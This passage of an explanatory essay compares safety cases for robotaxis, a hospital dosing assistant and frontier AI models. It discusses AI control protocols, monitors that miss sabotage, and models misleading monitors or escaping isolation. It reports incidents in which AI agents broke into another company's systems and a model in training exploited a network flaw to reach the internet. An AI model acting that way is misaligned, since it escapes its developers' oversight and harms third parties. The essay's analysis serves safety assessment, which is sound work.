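The comparison also depends on the estimate for human drivers. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo applies a 32 per cent correction to the human injury figures. Without it, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Other doubts are harder to quantify. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that newer equipment may explain part of the difference, because the human figures include old cars without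 automatic emergency braking. It also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warning that such totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, does offer independent support, though. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Despite the lower overall rate, Waymo's rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The institute's president also said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

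Waymo uses its other methods to decide whether a release is ready, and uses the crash data as a later check. That is sensible, because the 270 million miles were driven by many earlier versions of the software and none by a new release. The record is better evidence that Waymo's process produces safe releases than that the next release will be safe. The record also doesn't cover new conditions. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

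### Fault trees with numbers for driverless cars

Some engineers still want to calculate the total. *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, a 2024 conference presentation by Edge Case Research, proposes fault trees that use a range of failure rates for each component. The rate at which software overlooks pedestrians depends on light, weather and traffic, whereas a single rate suits a component such as a valve.

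The analyst records the time between errors of each component, in simulation and on the road, and makes a histogram for each. Software then calculates the tree thousands of times, using random values drawn from the histograms, to produce a distribution for the top event. Events in the middle of the tree, such as "the car brakes late", are common enough to measure, so engineers can check part of the calculation long before there are enough crashes to count.

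They can also check whether the simulator is realistic by comparing its histogram with the one from the road. The proposal measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the share of road results in each bar of the histogram and q is the share of simulator results. Suppose half of the gaps between errors on the road are shorter than an hour, but only a fifth of the gaps in the simulator are. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22. Identical histograms would give zero. Edge Case Research acknowledges that nobody knows how small D must be to be safe, and that the tree may lack conditions nobody has thought of.

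The presentation also multiplies probabilities at AND gates, which assumes that failures are independent, but a camera and a laser sensor may both fail in dense fog. Separate histograms can't show this, so the analyst would have to record which errors happen at the same time. The method is still a proposal, and the presentation contains no results from a real vehicle.

### What carries over to language models

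The method nuclear plants use to score near misses would work in the hospital. If clinicians miss 20 per cent of the harmful drafts that get past the checker, five such drafts amount to one expected harmful dose, even if the clinicians caught all five. A ward could count these drafts every month instead of waiting for an injury.

The 737 MAX shows that a hospital studying its clinicians should cause the underlying failure in a test system and let all its effects appear. A failed data feed, for example, might remove the kidney results, trigger two unrelated warnings and delay the next patient's draft. A study that plants a wrong dose on an otherwise normal screen would leave out the other problems the clinician has to deal with at the same time.

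The hospital could also easily copy Waymo's limits on a new release. It could begin with 500 drafts on one ward, exclude newborns and expand only if an audit's results match the predictions.

Confidence that comes from a narrow task is harder to transfer to a language model. A reactor operator follows written procedures, and a robotaxi only has to drive, though streets are unpredictable. People use the same language model for contracts, homework and drug doses. ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. But McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a car may have one per wheel, one per axle or motors only at the back, and the analyst has to consider every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so the analysis has to start from a particular product, such as the dosing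 assistant.

Hospitals that use language models also lack the long failure records that nuclear analysts have, and frequent updates make such records slow to build. At 10,000 drafts a year, the hospital would need three years without a harmful dose to support its limit of 1 in 10,000 from experience alone. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, each version would produce only 5,000 drafts. Waymo also changes its software often, but every version does the same job and its crashes can be counted in the same way. The hospital could combine its versions too, if it kept the task fixed, audited each version by the same method and checked that their error rates were similar. Even then, a new version could fail in a way that no earlier version did.

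## Do developers of frontier AI models make such cases?

OpenAI says it now writes safety cases for the training of its frontier models, meaning its most capable general-purpose ones. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Almost all of this work concerns catastrophes, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Some of it covers mistakes by the developer's staff, but very little covers mistakes by users of the finished products.

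### Subsystems first, then the whole

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose a procedure much like the hospital's. The developer describes the deployment and decides which outcomes would be unacceptable, then defends its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers will follow the terms of use. Next it divides the deployment into subsystems, assesses each one separately, and looks for ways they could cause a catastrophe together. Clymer and colleagues borrow fault tree analysis for this.

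Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses AI agents to write software and a second model to check their code. The agents sabotage one task in 10,000, and in tests the checker misses 5 per cent of sabotaged code. If the developer assesses the two separately, it will estimate one undetected sabotage in 200,000 tasks. But if the checker is a copy of the agent and misses half of its sabotage, the rate is one in 20,000. The developer would discover this only by assessing the two together.

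Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about a model:

- Inability: the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- Deference: AI advisers that have proved reliable judge it to be safe.

An inability argument rests mostly on model evaluations and gets weaker as models improve. A control argument rests on barriers, so it also needs evidence about the people who operate them. This procedure accounts for user errors and operational failures mainly through its assumptions about the setting. A developer that assumes without testing that its staff will answer every alert has left missed alerts out of its fault tree.

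### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) concerns a fictional AI assistant that refuses dangerous requests. The developer hires specialists to get harmful help from the assistant and records how much effort they need. It enters that effort in an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds beyond what people could do without it. More people give up when the safeguards are harder to evade.

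In a simplified example with invented numbers, 1,000 people attempt some harmful project each year. One in 1,000 succeeds alone, and one in 200 succeeds with the assistant's help.

| Situation | Successful projects per year |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5 |
| Safeguards make 90% give up on the assistant | 900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.005 = 1.4 |
| An easier way past them becomes known, and only 50% give up | 500 × 0.001 + 500 × 0.005 = 3 |

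The developer keeps testing after release, so that it notices the change from 1.4 to 3 and can respond before much harm occurs.

The specialists' effort was measured, but the number of people who would give up after that much effort is a judgement. The people who persist may also be unusually capable. If one in 50 of them succeeds instead of one in 200, the third row becomes 2.9. The same problem arose with the hospital's premature babies, where averages hid that two failures tend to occur together. The uplift model describes people who intend harm, so it does not cover a nurse who types the wrong weight.

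### From a benchmark score to a probability of harm

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, have developed a more general calculation. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that developers set thresholds for what a model can do, although capability is only a source of risk. Their method has six steps, in which the analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into measurable factors, estimates the risk without AI, picks indicators such as benchmarks, estimates how the factors change for a given score on those indicators, and combines the results.

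For cyberattacks there are four factors. With invented numbers, a scenario might look like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With a model that scores 60% on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $40 million | $90 million |

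Only the 60 per cent comes from the benchmark. Experts provide the 6 and the 0.15 by estimating what attackers could do with a model that reaches this score. They follow a version of the Delphi method, in which each expert gives a most likely value and a range, discusses them with the others and revises them. Software then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of the damage, which allows claims such as "a 10 per cent probability of more than $200 million a year".

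Few people know both AI and a particular kind of crime well, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. Using models saves time but adds little independent evidence if they have learned from the same experts' writing. The results are also hard to check because there is hardly any data on actual harm from AI.

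Errors in the three estimates multiply, so if the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success were each twice as high as the experts think, the total damage would be eight times as high, or $720 million. Experts who share a mistaken picture of attackers could easily be wrong in the same direction on all three. In that case, the software will report too narrow a range if it draws the three values independently.

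Still, the method shows why experts' estimates differ. If one expert estimates $40 million and another $90 million, they can find that they disagree only about the number of attempts, and look for evidence on that. Murray and colleagues suggest using such results in a safety case to support the claim that the developer has identified and estimated the main hazards.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the method that nuclear analysts use, but treats precise probabilities as out of reach for new kinds of AI risk. An assessor examines what the system can do, what it knows and what it can act on, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. For each path, the assessor chooses a likelihood band and a severity band, often a factor of ten wide, and records the reasons. Benchmarks, attacks by testers and experience from use help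 the assessor decide between bands. A workbook then turns the estimates into a report card.

According to Murray and colleagues, the likelihood comes from a product:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Each probability depends on the one before it, so the formula doesn't assume independence. With invented values of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1, the result is 0.0009. A benchmark mainly informs the first factor. If a new test established with certainty that the model had the capability, the result would rise only to 0.001. Most of the uncertainty is in the other two factors, where the assessor has to rely on judgement.

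Wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse for comparing designs. If each band runs from one power of ten to the next, the hospital's designs with 0.00026 and 0.00045 harmful doses per draft fall into the same band. Two others, with 0.000099 and 0.00012, fall into different bands even though they are almost equally safe.

Wisakanto and colleagues also consider fault trees insufficient for AI. They argue that a neural network can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, as a power grid can be divided into generators and transformers, and that an AI system may find ways to fail that are missing from the tree. The first objection matters less if the tree treats the whole model as a single basic event, as the hospital's does. The second is harder to answer, because a model that looks for ways around a barrier can create a new path to failure after the analyst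 has finished the tree.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 showed that tests before deployment miss failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff who used a model built for long tasks saw failures the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Like Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the September incident involved both an operational failure and a model that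 used it.

Eight days later, on 28 September, the company published its guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

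The documentation covers three technical subjects: how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the test environment contains it, and how well monitors detect misbehaviour. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the rules for staff and managers:

- A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case looks for holes in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer.
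- The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
- If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.
- OpenAI publishes the results of its investigations into serious incidents.

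The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong. The automatic pause deals well with unanswered alerts, an operational failure, because the run stops if staff don't respond. But it protects only against misbehaviour that the monitor detects, so the case still needs evidence on how much the monitor misses.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company, which is why users are largely absent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Nuclear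 regulators similarly score near misses.

By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before each new stage. Four layers of protection apply throughout. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and later more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

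The layers can still fail together, for example if a model misleads its monitor and also finds a gap in its isolation. OpenAI tests the isolation layer by having its strongest models try to break out. To estimate the combined risk, OpenAI would also need to know how often the monitors miss the attempts that succeed.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that the team will assess:

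1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The strength of the second and third claims depends on the fourth. Suppose monitors find no attempt at subversion in 30,000 internal tasks. By the rule of 3/n, the 95 per cent upper limit is one attempt in 10,000 tasks if the monitors catch every attempt, but it rises to one in 2,000 if they catch only a fifth.

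Apollo will publish two reports, including unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### What the other developers and the UK institute have published

Anthropic now commits to producing a Risk Report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi explains that these reports describe possible threats, the evidence about them, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and that they review earlier decisions. This is much of what a safety case contains. But Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so he thinks the whole arrangement depends on trust. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model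 that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels".

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a control argument. Both help developers structure evidence about dangerous models, but neither covers ordinary product errors such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

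Buhl and colleagues state that the "developer" in their proposal does not include companies that build products on somebody else's model. The supplier of the dosing assistant is such a company, so it would have to write its own case.

User errors occur inside AI companies, where employees review code that AI agents have written. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a hypothetical typical developer, based on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they found that reviewers see the agent's explanation next to its code and tend to accept it. Something similar happens when a clinician reads a draft dose before working one out.

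The researchers also found problems of timing. OpenAI said at the time that it monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with results after about 30 minutes. If a reviewer accepts a harmful change after ten minutes, the monitor can help repair the damage but can't prevent it, so it would be a mistake to count it as a barrier in a fault tree. When a new model arrives, the monitor applies rules written for the old one until somebody updates them. Some duties, such as withdrawing a model approved for temporary use, had no publicly named owner.

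Work about developers' own systems covers integration and operational failures, especially since Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and OpenAI's incidents, but it covers customers' errors much less. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic has criticised single-prompt tests because they can miss what happens as a conversation develops. Longer simulated conversations would help, but the Oxford trial of medical advice found that simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones.

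### Do these cases follow established practice?

Safety researchers at the University of York, where engineers developed Goal Structuring Notation, say that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects mainly to when AI developers make the case. In aviation, engineers begin the case during design and maintain it until the system is retired. The AI proposals mostly justify a release after training, on the grounds that tests found nothing too dangerous. Engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions throughout its development, so the fact that it didn't crash in tests is only one part of the argument that it is safe.

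Supporters point to the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record gives AI developers no reason to expect the same benefit if they don't adopt the techniques behind it.

Some of their objections concern details. One influential AI proposal recommends reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. They also object that in one of the templates, evidence supports a claim directly, with no argument. That objection seems too strict, because Adelard's definitions of the notation recommend an argument node but make it optional.

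The proposals had anticipated part of the main criticism. Clymer and colleagues wrote that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. OpenAI's guidelines, which came out after the York paper, now require a case before or during training. Developers can also reply that they have less control over their product than aircraft engineers do. An engineer chooses the shape of a wing, whereas a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it, so the case has to rely more on tests. This reply applies to the model's abilities, but not to the training data, the model's internet access or the staffing of the alert desk, which developers decide in advance.

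Other critics think safety cases are the wrong tool. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that having to argue for safety distorts people's thinking, and wants developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case consists of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. But Leveson raised the same worry as Greenblatt about safety cases in older industries, so it applies to safety cases done well too.

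The York paper also contains an example safety case, whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe in a stated setting. The example addresses two hazards, dangerous output about weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Each has controls during development, at release and afterwards, and the results are placeholders such as "X%". The example covers far more of the system's life than an evaluation does. But both hazards concern what the model does, so the example would not cover a data feed that drops a test result. Habli's own BIG argument would suit the hospital better because it has a separate part for system safety.

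### What the law requires

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) nor New York's RAISE Act requires one structured argument that a whole deployment, including its users, is safe. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before release, assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and send the state regular summaries of those assessments. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an overdose in one hospital is far below the threshold. The RAISE Act also relies on published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents.

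The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the code must explain in a report why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Those are the central claim and the scope of a safety case. However, the report covers "systemic" risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Everyday product errors mostly fall under other rules, such as those for medical devices.

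OpenAI responded to both sets of requirements in May 2026 with a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies to models the company has released and to some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a public account of how the company's practices fit the new laws, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's decisions.

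OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest requiring developers to show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They do not specify who would enforce this. They favour setting the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step.

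Such a threshold could determine when a developer has to write a safety case, but not whether a product is safe, because the hospital's safest and riskiest designs could use the same model, with the same perplexity.
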